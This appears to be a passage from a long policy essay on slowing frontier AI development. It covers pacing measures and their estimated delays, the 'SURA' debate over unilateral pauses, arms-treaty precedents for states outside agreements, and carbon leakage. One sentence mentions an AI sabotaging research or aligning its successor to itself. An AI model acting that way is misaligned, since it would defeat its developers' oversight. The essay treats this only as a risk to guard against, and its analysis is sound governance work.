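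Others have extended the two-player results to more players, but most of these extensions don't model an agreement that binds only some developers. Fudenberg and Koh say that their result for perfect observation holds for any number of companies. Each company that stops knows the rest will see it and stop in turn, until the last one also prefers to stop. This requires every company to be rational and known to be rational, whereas leakage arguments concern an outsider that nobody trusts to stop.

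Tan argues that the loss from a catastrophe still cancels out with more players, because every player suffers it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the same payoffs to any number of developers and considers deals between pairs of them. Its formula for when a developer deploys is the same as Tan's and does not include how many others have made a deal.

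We can't use any of these models to predict how a third state would respond to an agreement between the United States and China, or whether the two powers would keep their agreement as that state caught up. Every player in the models can build frontier AI from the start, while a third state might be able to do so only because idle engineers and chips had moved there. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are, but they expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more players. In models of environmental treaties, by contrast, each state decides whether to join.

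## How much time restraint buys and when to use a lead

Delaying training by six weeks can delay dangerous capabilities by much less. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The day after the announcement, Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

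The group has made similar estimates for other measures. One is a waiting period after training, during which a company may not use its new model to help build better ones. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days on its own as an experiment. Another measure is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that may go toward making models more capable.

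| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
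| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities | Intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI builds better AI) | About a year |

### Why the delays differ so much

The project's model simulates progress as a loop. Researchers, AI models and computing power produce better algorithms, which are used with the chips set aside for training to produce a stronger model. That model then does more of the research, so the next round goes faster. A rule slows this loop only if it takes away an input or makes the developer use one less efficiently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the main inputs as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and human and automated labour.

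A waiting period takes away the best automated labour. A simplified calculation shows why this costs more as progress speeds up. Suppose that a company's research speed is proportional to the usefulness of the best model it may use, and that this usefulness doubles every T days. A waiting period of w days cuts the company's speed to

2^(−w/T)

of what it would otherwise be. If usefulness doubles every 120 days, a 60-day wait leaves 71 per cent of the speed and a 14-day wait leaves 92 per cent. If it doubles every 60 days, the same waits leave 50 and 85 per cent. This is probably why the estimated delay is longer for the later milestone, which comes after AI has taken over the research.

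Delaying a pretraining run slows progress very little, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the postponed run can use them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They can cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and China might steal them or they might spread in other ways. This is a serious weakness in a partial agreement, since an outsider that stole the methods could use them in training before the company that invented them did.

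The cap works at once because it takes chips away from research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under the cap, research falls to about 19 per cent, serving customers rises to 51 per cent, and safety and other work that doesn't make models more capable gets nearly three times as much as before.

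All these figures are very uncertain. The waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and Larsen and Dean call their own estimate rough. The later part of the simulation can't be checked against experience, because nobody has seen AI research run almost entirely by AI. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of weeks, because it follows from which inputs each measure removes.

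Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a larger total delay from the 14-day wait but still finds it hopelessly small. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from loss of control, the waits add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström acknowledges that this assumes all progress stops during each wait. In practice, Anthropic would keep working with its previous model, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project's figures are so much lower.

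A pause can also be useful even if it barely delays the next model. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks mainly to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft. If it succeeds, the next model will be safer even if it arrives only three days later. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining one set of models might turn to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what Anthropic would otherwise have done with its chips.

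### Months of delay and years of work

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for work on alignment. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the waiting period he proposes would provide less than six months. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and his plan has other parts, but a delay of a full year would require something closer to the 15 per cent cap.

Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research as companies hope.

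Part of this disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and each extra year halves it. Two years would reduce it to 5 per cent, but getting it below 1 per cent would take five years. The rest of the disagreement is about how quickly alignment research will progress, and there is no good way to settle that beforehand.

A long slowdown can still be dangerous, because small monthly risks add up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives less than 1 per cent existential risk per month as an example of a limit that a government might set. A company that stayed at that limit would run a risk of about 11 per cent over one year and 70 per cent over ten. A long slowdown would therefore need a limit that became much stricter over time.

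China limits how much of this delay a coalition of democratic states could use. The table assumes that developers comply with each measure, and Chinese developers would not have to. The best public Chinese models are about seven or eight months behind, so a five-month delay would still leave the American companies slightly ahead if nothing leaked. A one-year delay would eliminate their lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland and colleagues think China would slow down at least somewhat, because its companies would have less to copy.

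A long waiting period could also cancel one of the leader's advantages. In August Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If Chinese models are less than nine months behind, Chinese researchers would then have better AI assistants than American researchers, though the Americans would still have far more chips.

Parrack argues that pacing might slow the United States only slightly overall, or not at all. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. If so, pacing would preserve more of the lead than critics expect, but it would also provide less extra time, and the benefit would be fewer accidents.

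Parrack also thinks the United States could rebuild a lead after using it up. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, an American company that had lost its lead would need a little under seven months to get six months ahead again. But it would have to race to do so, when the models were more dangerous than they are now.

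### The dispute over stopping first

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, and might reduce overall safety, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). This is the leakage objection applied to a single company. A long public argument about it began in November, after the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA".

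Scott Alexander used "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) for the view that companies which take alignment seriously must stop whether or not others do, that their employees should quit, and that a country which takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China races on. He defined SURA as coming "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition and sets out Alexander's argument.

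Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C, his name for everything else. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
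3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

If the careful companies stop now, or lose their careful staff, they won't have a lead to use in the second step. Alexander therefore thinks SURA gives up the more likely route to survival to try to improve the chances of the less likely one, and may not even improve them. He thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of assumptions: that alignment is close to hopeless under race conditions, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

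In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that hardly anyone should want the version Alexander attacked. He proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its frontier training runs, and perhaps also to its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and offer to adapt the definition as others joined. Its staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

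Irving argues that getting companies to promise to stop if the others do is no easier than getting a company to stop unconditionally, because a promise like that commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. Companies seldom act on such evidence, and an unconditional stop does not require them to interpret it first.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts more of Alexander's case. He agrees that a global pause would be best and that preparing for its failure makes sense, but he thinks the world can do both at once. He also thinks, though he is unsure, that a reasonable amount of pressure to stop probably helps even if the race continues, and he warns that extreme pressure could do harm.

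Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the principle behind Plan C. He judges a rule by what would happen if everybody followed it. A rule that good companies should get as far ahead as possible would lead every company that considers itself good to race. He argues that in practice the plan amounts to a nationalist call to beat everyone else, even though its supporters have better motives.

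Alexander answered that his first choice remained a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejected telling the better side to surrender once bargaining had failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons, including that the evil of war is no reason for Ukraine to stop fighting and that no country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

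Pace finds these comparisons too kind to the companies. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, then defeat the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would hardly reward the citizens. The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side is itself a danger to everyone. For AI, that depends on how likely a careful company is to cause a catastrophe, which also determines whether its lead is worth protecting.

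### Whether a lead will be there and be used

Plan C works only if the careful companies still have a lead when AI becomes critically dangerous. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic as following much the same plan and expects it to have less than a month of lead to use. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So the lead might be a few weeks if Anthropic is the only careful company, and many months if all its American rivals join the pause. But a joint pause among competitors already needs much of the cooperation that makes Plan A difficult.

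They would also have to recognise when to stop, which must be before they build the dangerous system but not so early that they waste some of the lead. To release their AI just before a rival catches up, they would have to know that rival's schedule closely, but current estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several months depending on the tests. Irving's doubt about conditional promises applies here too, because the evidence that they had reached the critical point would almost certainly be ambiguous.

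Racing also uses up time that careful companies might want later. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but argues that it lets Anthropic set an example for others, which he calls a "race to the top". He says a company that isn't leading can also do this to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a reason not to be first, since Anthropic could keep much of the good influence without pushing others to go faster.

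It is hard to know whether a company would stop when its models were most valuable. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. Anthropic is also one of the companies that weakened earlier promises to pause unilaterally. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are better evidence than a promise because they require a sacrifice now, but Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait that it wants the law to impose on everyone.

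### Whether a stop would move others

The case for stopping early depends on rivals responding. Other company heads voiced support for Amodei's first essay on pacing within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), but doing so didn't require them to stop anything.

Practices can also spread. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic over another company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the other company why, and that company often becomes much more interested in the practice. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators less than three weeks before the White House accord recommended similar steps. The promise may have helped, but governments and companies were already alarmed by the incidents at OpenAI when the essay appeared. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind, so this is weak evidence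 that rivals would copy a halt.

OpenAI's forced pauses are a closer comparison, and they did not bring about a general halt. But OpenAI paused because of its own safety problems and did not invite anyone to join. No leading company has yet tried what Irving proposes, so both sides are guessing how others would respond.

It is possible to work out how likely a response would have to be. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post explains Anthropic's position by supposing an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. The risks are then 20 and 40 per cent. Suppose also that a general pause would lower the risk to 5 per cent, and that there won't be one unless Anthropic stops first. If q is the chance that others follow, the risk after a permanent stop is

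5q + 40(1 − q) per cent

This is below 20 per cent only if q is more than about 57 per cent, which looks far too optimistic for one company acting alone.

The result changes if the company resumes after a few months when nobody has followed. It would have lost some of its lead but might well still finish first, so suppose the risk rises to 24 per cent instead of 40. The pause is then worthwhile if q is more than about 21 per cent. If the company lost so much of its lead that the risk rose to 30 per cent, q would have to be more than 40 per cent. A short trial can therefore make sense when a permanent stop does not, but only if the company's lead is long enough. A company with a three-week lead would probably lose first place during a three-month pause.

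These numbers also depend on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals. If the risk were 30 per cent with Anthropic in front and 35 per cent without it, even a permanent stop would be worthwhile at a q of about 17 per cent. Much of the dispute about stopping first is therefore about how much safer the careful companies are.

### Slowing early or late

Time is probably worth more later, when there are more capable models to study. Amodei compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Lifland and colleagues also want more time with capable AIs, which could help with safety research and improve institutions, provided developers can build them safely.

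But a company or state that saves its lead for later may not have it when the time comes. Suppose each month of delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point now and by two points at the critical stage. A coalition with a six-month lead could lower the risk by three points if it used the lead now, or by twelve if it used all of it at the critical stage. If competition had cut the lead to one month by then, the reduction would be only two points. With these figures, saving the lead makes sense only if more than a quarter of it survives and the coalition then uses it.

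There are other reasons to start early. Fudenberg and Koh's model, described in the previous section, suggests that rivals respond more readily before companies have gone far beyond what safety research can handle. Security work also loses much of its value if it comes after a theft. Parrack points out that pacing gives American companies time to protect themselves against espionage, and that China could otherwise take much of the lead overnight.

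The choice of measure also affects when a lead is used. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a cap on research computing slows progress immediately, while restricting the use of new models for AI research helps more in the long run. They would ideally combine the two. Lifland and colleagues note that restricting new models also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself instead of to people. A cap could therefore use some of the lead now, and a waiting period for new models could use more of it later, as AI does more of the research.

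This kind of gradual slowdown avoids part of the objection to a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. He sees pacing differently because a government can let development speed up when it is comfortable with security and slow it when institutions can't keep up. But nobody has agreed on how to do this, and a government that adjusted the speed too late would have the same problem as a company waiting for the critical moment.

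### Companies and states

The arguments against a single company stopping alone are considerably weaker against a country doing so. A company that stops leaves its closest competitors free to continue, and its lead over them may be only a few weeks. A government can bind all the companies on its territory, so the lead that matters is the longer one over foreign developers. It can also restrict chip exports while its companies slow down. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could impose pacing with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers while it worked out a better rule.

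These arguments are even weaker against an agreement, because the parties to an agreement stop because the others do, while SURA means stopping without any promise from others. Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, is itself a partial agreement, since less careful companies would remain outside it. His essay is about the timing and terms of restraint, and it gives no general reason to think that a partial agreement would be worse than none.

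Lifland's plan for the United States to pause before it has a deal with China combines the two. It is close to Irving's pause, but applied to a state. It does not meet Alexander's definition of SURA because it includes a plan for failure, which is to resume slowly. If China refused, the United States would lose part of its lead. The conduct of AI companies is weak evidence of whether China would respond, because that depends on how governments behave.

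## Arms treaties and the conduct of states that stayed out

Several arms treaties have come into force without some of the states that mattered most, so there is a record of what outsiders did next. Most carried on much as before. A few cut back, usually where the weapon was of little use to them or they had a substitute. There is hardly any evidence that an outsider armed faster because the members had disarmed, but fear of outsiders has led several members to withdraw.

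### How to tell whether a treaty changed anything

A state outside a treaty may change its conduct for reasons that have nothing to do with the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, more than five years before 122 states signed the treaty that bans them. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in the same month, according to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025*. The treaty can't have caused the American moratorium, but growing public concern about mines probably led to both.

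Comparing members with outsiders can also mislead, because states choose whether to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has about 190 members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel did not sign it. India and Pakistan have since tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe that Israel has them too. But the treaty doesn't explain the whole difference between these three and its members, since a state that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue more generally that states may keep to a treaty mainly because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Researchers try to correct for this self-selection by estimating how likely each state was to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control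 Treaties Work?*, did so for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Even this correction doesn't help much if the treaty also affects outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty leads each member to lay 10,000 fewer mines a year, and that stigma leads each outsider to lay 4,000 fewer. Comparing the two groups would put the effect at 6,000 and miss the outsiders' reduction. If the treaty instead led each outsider to lay 3,000 more mines, the comparison would put the effect at 13,000, and this leakage would make the treaty look better than it was.

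Researchers who study outsiders therefore check whether conduct changed soon after the treaty, whether the use of similar weapons it did not cover changed as well, and how officials explained their decisions at the time. It also helps to know whether the state gave up something it wanted. Bower (2017) uses such evidence in *Norms without the Great Powers* to argue that the mine ban influenced states that never joined, including the United States. This method can make an effect plausible, but nobody can observe how the same state would have acted without the treaty.

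### Atmospheric nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and all three countries kept testing underground. France, which had exploded its first bomb in 1960, refused to join. China also refused, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

France had been testing nuclear weapons underground in Algeria, but in 1966 it moved to French Polynesia and resumed testing in the atmosphere. It continued atmospheric tests until September 1974, and China did so until October 1980.

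France and China, which stayed out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, carried out far fewer atmospheric tests than its members gave up. They conducted roughly 70 after the treaty, or about four a year. The United States and the Soviet Union had conducted more than 100 in 1962 alone, though that was an exceptional year. Even if the treaty had caused every French and Chinese test, the number of atmospheric tests would still have fallen steeply. The treaty probably caused few or none of those tests, because both states already wanted nuclear arsenals.

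France's decision to stop atmospheric testing is some of the better evidence that a treaty can affect a state outside it. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973 because they were worried about fallout. They could not accuse France of breaking a treaty it had never signed, so Australia argued that a rule against atmospheric testing had come to bind every state. In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings, and tested that summer and the next. New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test site with a cabinet minister on board, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France.

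In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move its testing underground after that summer's tests. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that French statements to this effect were legally binding and left it nothing to decide. It never ruled on whether atmospheric tests were lawful.

The timing suggests that the pressure had some effect, and the treaty gave France's critics a standard to appeal to. But France moved its tests underground rather than ending them, and it exploded bombs under its Pacific atolls from 1975 until 1996. China, which faced no court case, kept testing in the atmosphere for six years after France stopped, even though it too had learned to test underground.

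### Landmines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 outlaws antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. By late 2025, 166 states were members and 31 were not, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

Most states outside the Mine Ban Treaty were not laying mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that four governments outside the treaty used mines between mid-2024 and October 2025: Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It listed twelve states outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Human Rights Watch (2024), one of the campaign's founders, credits the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers.

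Much of this restraint may have had little to do with the treaty, because a government at peace seldom needs to lay mines. Myanmar's army, which has been fighting armed groups for decades, has used mines every year since the campaign published its first report in 1999.

The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines in the long wars it later fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its allies gave it a reason to avoid them. By 2025 it was the only one of NATO's 32 members outside the treaty, which barred the others' troops from helping it lay mines. In June 2022 the Biden administration went further and adopted a policy that borrowed the treaty's wording. Outside the Korean Peninsula, the United States would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The borrowed wording suggests that the administration considered the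 treaty relevant to its own conduct.

The United States made an exception for Korea, where its planners thought mines might help to stop an invasion. On 20 November 2024, the same administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* describes this as ending a 32-year moratorium on exports. Stigma seems to have restrained the United States when it had little use for mines, but not when a partner at war needed them.

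Russia has shown no comparable restraint and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2023, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024), it became the first state to vote against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty.

A few states outside the mine ban treaty are still moving towards it. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Laos, which has not joined, promised to report voluntarily on its mines. Lebanon has since joined as well, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon's decision is the most significant of these because the country has a long history of conflict with a neighbour that has not joined, while the two Pacific states were unlikely ever to lay a mine.

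### Cluster munitions and the money behind them

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 convention that bans them, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea have not. Campaigners therefore also put pressure on the producers' customers and investors.

Belgium banned investment in makers of cluster munitions in 2007, and several other countries later did the same. In August 2016 Textron, the last American producer, announced that it would stop making them. It blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. A few months earlier, the US government had held up deliveries of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia because of how the Saudi-led coalition was using them in Yemen. Production ended in a country that had never joined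 the Convention on Cluster Munitions, largely because the producer had lost its export market. The convention probably contributed by making the weapon more controversial, but the deaths in Yemen might have closed that market anyway.

Financial pressure worked less well on Hanwha, a South Korean group that some European investors had excluded. In response, it moved its cluster-munitions business into a separate company in 2020. Hanwha became easier to invest in, but the South Korean armed forces still wanted the weapons, and production continued under a different owner with less to lose.

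The effect on American policy was limited too. The United States kept its stockpile and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the convention, have used them in the war. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention, also citing the threat from Russia. In August 2026, Yusupov reported in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that threats of new purchases had since appeared.

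### Members that left because of an outsider

The mine ban has lost more members. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it. They argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their armies needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced a similar decision two weeks later. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not allow suspension. The convention now has 162 members, according to ABC News.

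Military need doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. The Finnish armed forces said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against leaving, and its commander said that far more effective weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave to defend itself. Russia was already laying mines in Ukraine when all three said this, so something else must have changed by the spring of 2025. Governments may have wanted to show resolve, or become less confident that allies would help them.

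Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). This is a serious objection to a partial treaty even without leakage, because members can be at a disadvantage when an outsider does only what it would have done anyway. However, Ukraine had not given up all its own mines. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found increasing signs that it was using antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025.

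Finland gave up much more, destroying about a million mines after it joined in 2012. Overton (2026) reports in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the country now wants to buy a million. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have also indicated that they will start producing mines. For these states, the convention looks like a long and expensive interruption. The results are much better across all its members, which have destroyed over 55 million mines. Of these members, 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

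Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. A partial treaty can therefore leave much of the harm in place, but there is no evidence that either country laid more mines because other states had banned them.

Fear of outsiders has also helped to end agreements between great powers. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which was a party. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Washington and Moscow destroyed 2,692 missiles, while China, which was not bound by the treaty, built large numbers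 of missiles of the same range. When the United States withdrew in 2019, its main complaint was that Russia had cheated, but American officials also objected to China's freedom to build. China had its own reasons for wanting the missiles, above all a possible war over Taiwan, so its build-up was closer to catch-up than to leakage.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could break up in the same way if a third state began to catch up. Finke thinks this might even give members a legal reason to leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances, and that might include an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building AI more advanced than the members'.

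Finke would rather include an explicit right to leave at four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead. The clause would limit the harm from leakage, because members would not have to remain bound by the agreement while they lost their lead. It would also make the agreement easier to abandon over a false alarm. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

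### Limits that covered the wrong thing or the wrong states

Members of a treaty can also keep competing in whatever it doesn't limit. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers. The five navies then built dozens of cruisers, many of them at those limits.

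A conference in 1927 failed to set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

Pressure also came from Germany, which was not a party to the Washington treaty, though the peace settlement of 1919 limited its navy. In 1929 it began building a small but heavily armed warship, and France responded with a fast battleship. But members built most of the new cruisers to compete with one another, so these were not leakage. The cruisers reduced the treaty's benefit but probably did not cancel it, because the members also gave up many battleships they would otherwise have built. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success.

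A ceiling on training compute could lead to the same kind of substitution, as developers turned to better data and algorithms. MIRI's proposal would therefore restrict research too.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, and neither have the American allies that rely on nuclear protection. Some 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with an agreement to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but members put off setting up a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The nuclear-armed states have been spending more on their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American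 and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

The ban is unlikely to have caused this spending. Its members had no nuclear weapons to give up, so their joining gave other states no new advantage. The ban does show that states without a weapon may have little influence over those that have it, at least in the first nine years. An AI treaty signed by every country except the United States and China would probably have the same difficulty.

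### What carries over to frontier AI

In some ways frontier AI would be easier to restrain than mines. Armed groups in ten member states of the mine ban were still using mines in 2024 and 2025, many of them improvised, and social media posts suggest that individuals in Ukraine make them too. Only a few companies can build frontier AI, and they need enormous data centres. An outsider would find it hard to start a large project in secret, much as France could not hide an atmospheric nuclear explosion. But a small team can develop better algorithms without anyone outside seeing its work.

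Having few developers also means that governments and campaigners know where to apply pressure. Frontier AI is so expensive that developers depend heavily on investors and customers, but their pressure may work less well than it did on Textron, which gave up only a small part of its business. A company such as Z.ai would have to give up most of what its investors are paying for. Chinese companies also have a large market at home. If foreign investors left, the Chinese state or less scrupulous investors could replace them, and development could continue, as production did after Hanwha's reorganisation. Some environmental treaties use trade measures against outsiders, which would apply more direct pressure.

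Frontier AI would be harder to stigmatize than mines and cluster bombs. Those weapons have maimed many thousands of people, whose injuries campaigners could show to governments. The worst harm from frontier AI has not happened yet, and people use the same models every day for ordinary work. It might be easier to stigmatize one reckless practice, such as using a new model for AI research before anyone outside the company has tested it, than frontier AI as a whole.

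The arms treaties differ from an agreement on frontier AI most in what a state gives up by holding back. France could test underground, and the Latvian army thought it had better weapons than mines. Even the United States, which had more alternatives than any other state, kept an exception for the one place where it expected to need mines. A government that believes frontier AI could give it a decisive advantage over its rivals has much more to lose. The humanitarian treaties therefore give little reason to expect that disapproval alone would restrain China, or any other state that thought it could win.

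On the other hand, loss of control over a powerful AI could destroy the state that built it, whereas mines mainly hurt enemies and local civilians. If an outsider's government came to believe this, it might slow down out of self-interest, as rivals do in some of the models. We can't infer from the arms treaties how likely that is, because none of the weapons they covered threatened its owner in the same way.

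Norms can also take too long to influence states that stay out of a treaty. France stopped testing in the atmosphere eleven years after the test ban, and China seventeen years after it. The American lead over China in AI is only months, so even if a norm against reckless AI development began to influence China within two years, that would be too late to protect the lead during a pause.

It could matter more in a halt of several decades, when the main task would be to keep new states out of the field. None of the treaties described here led a state to take up a weapon because the members had given it up. But frontier AI is a more valuable industry than mines or cluster bombs ever were, and a halt would leave idle engineers and chips that a newcomer could use to enter it.

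## Environmental treaties and measured leakage

Economists have estimated leakage in carbon dioxide emissions since the early 1990s, but nobody has counted how many mines or missiles outsiders built because a treaty's members had given theirs up. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines the leakage rate for emissions in the same way as the one for AI, with emissions in place of development. Very few of the economists' estimates reach 100 per cent.

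### How one country's restraint raises emissions elsewhere

Industry may move abroad. A carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in the country that charges it, so foreign steelmakers win customers and investors build new mills elsewhere. When some countries burn less coal and oil, the world price may also fall, leading others to burn more. Finally, other countries may free ride. If cuts elsewhere reduce the damage from climate change, these countries have less reason to cut their own emissions.

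Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish free riding from leakage and add an income effect, since a country's wealth affects how much it will pay for a clean environment. For AI, all three would count as leakage, because in each case restraint inside the coalition causes extra activity outside it.

Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, work out the leakage rate, L, for the fuel and industry routes. If countries share one fuel market but make their own energy-intensive goods,

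L = (1 − θ)D / ((1 − θ)D + ψ)

If they share one market for the goods but each has its own fuel,

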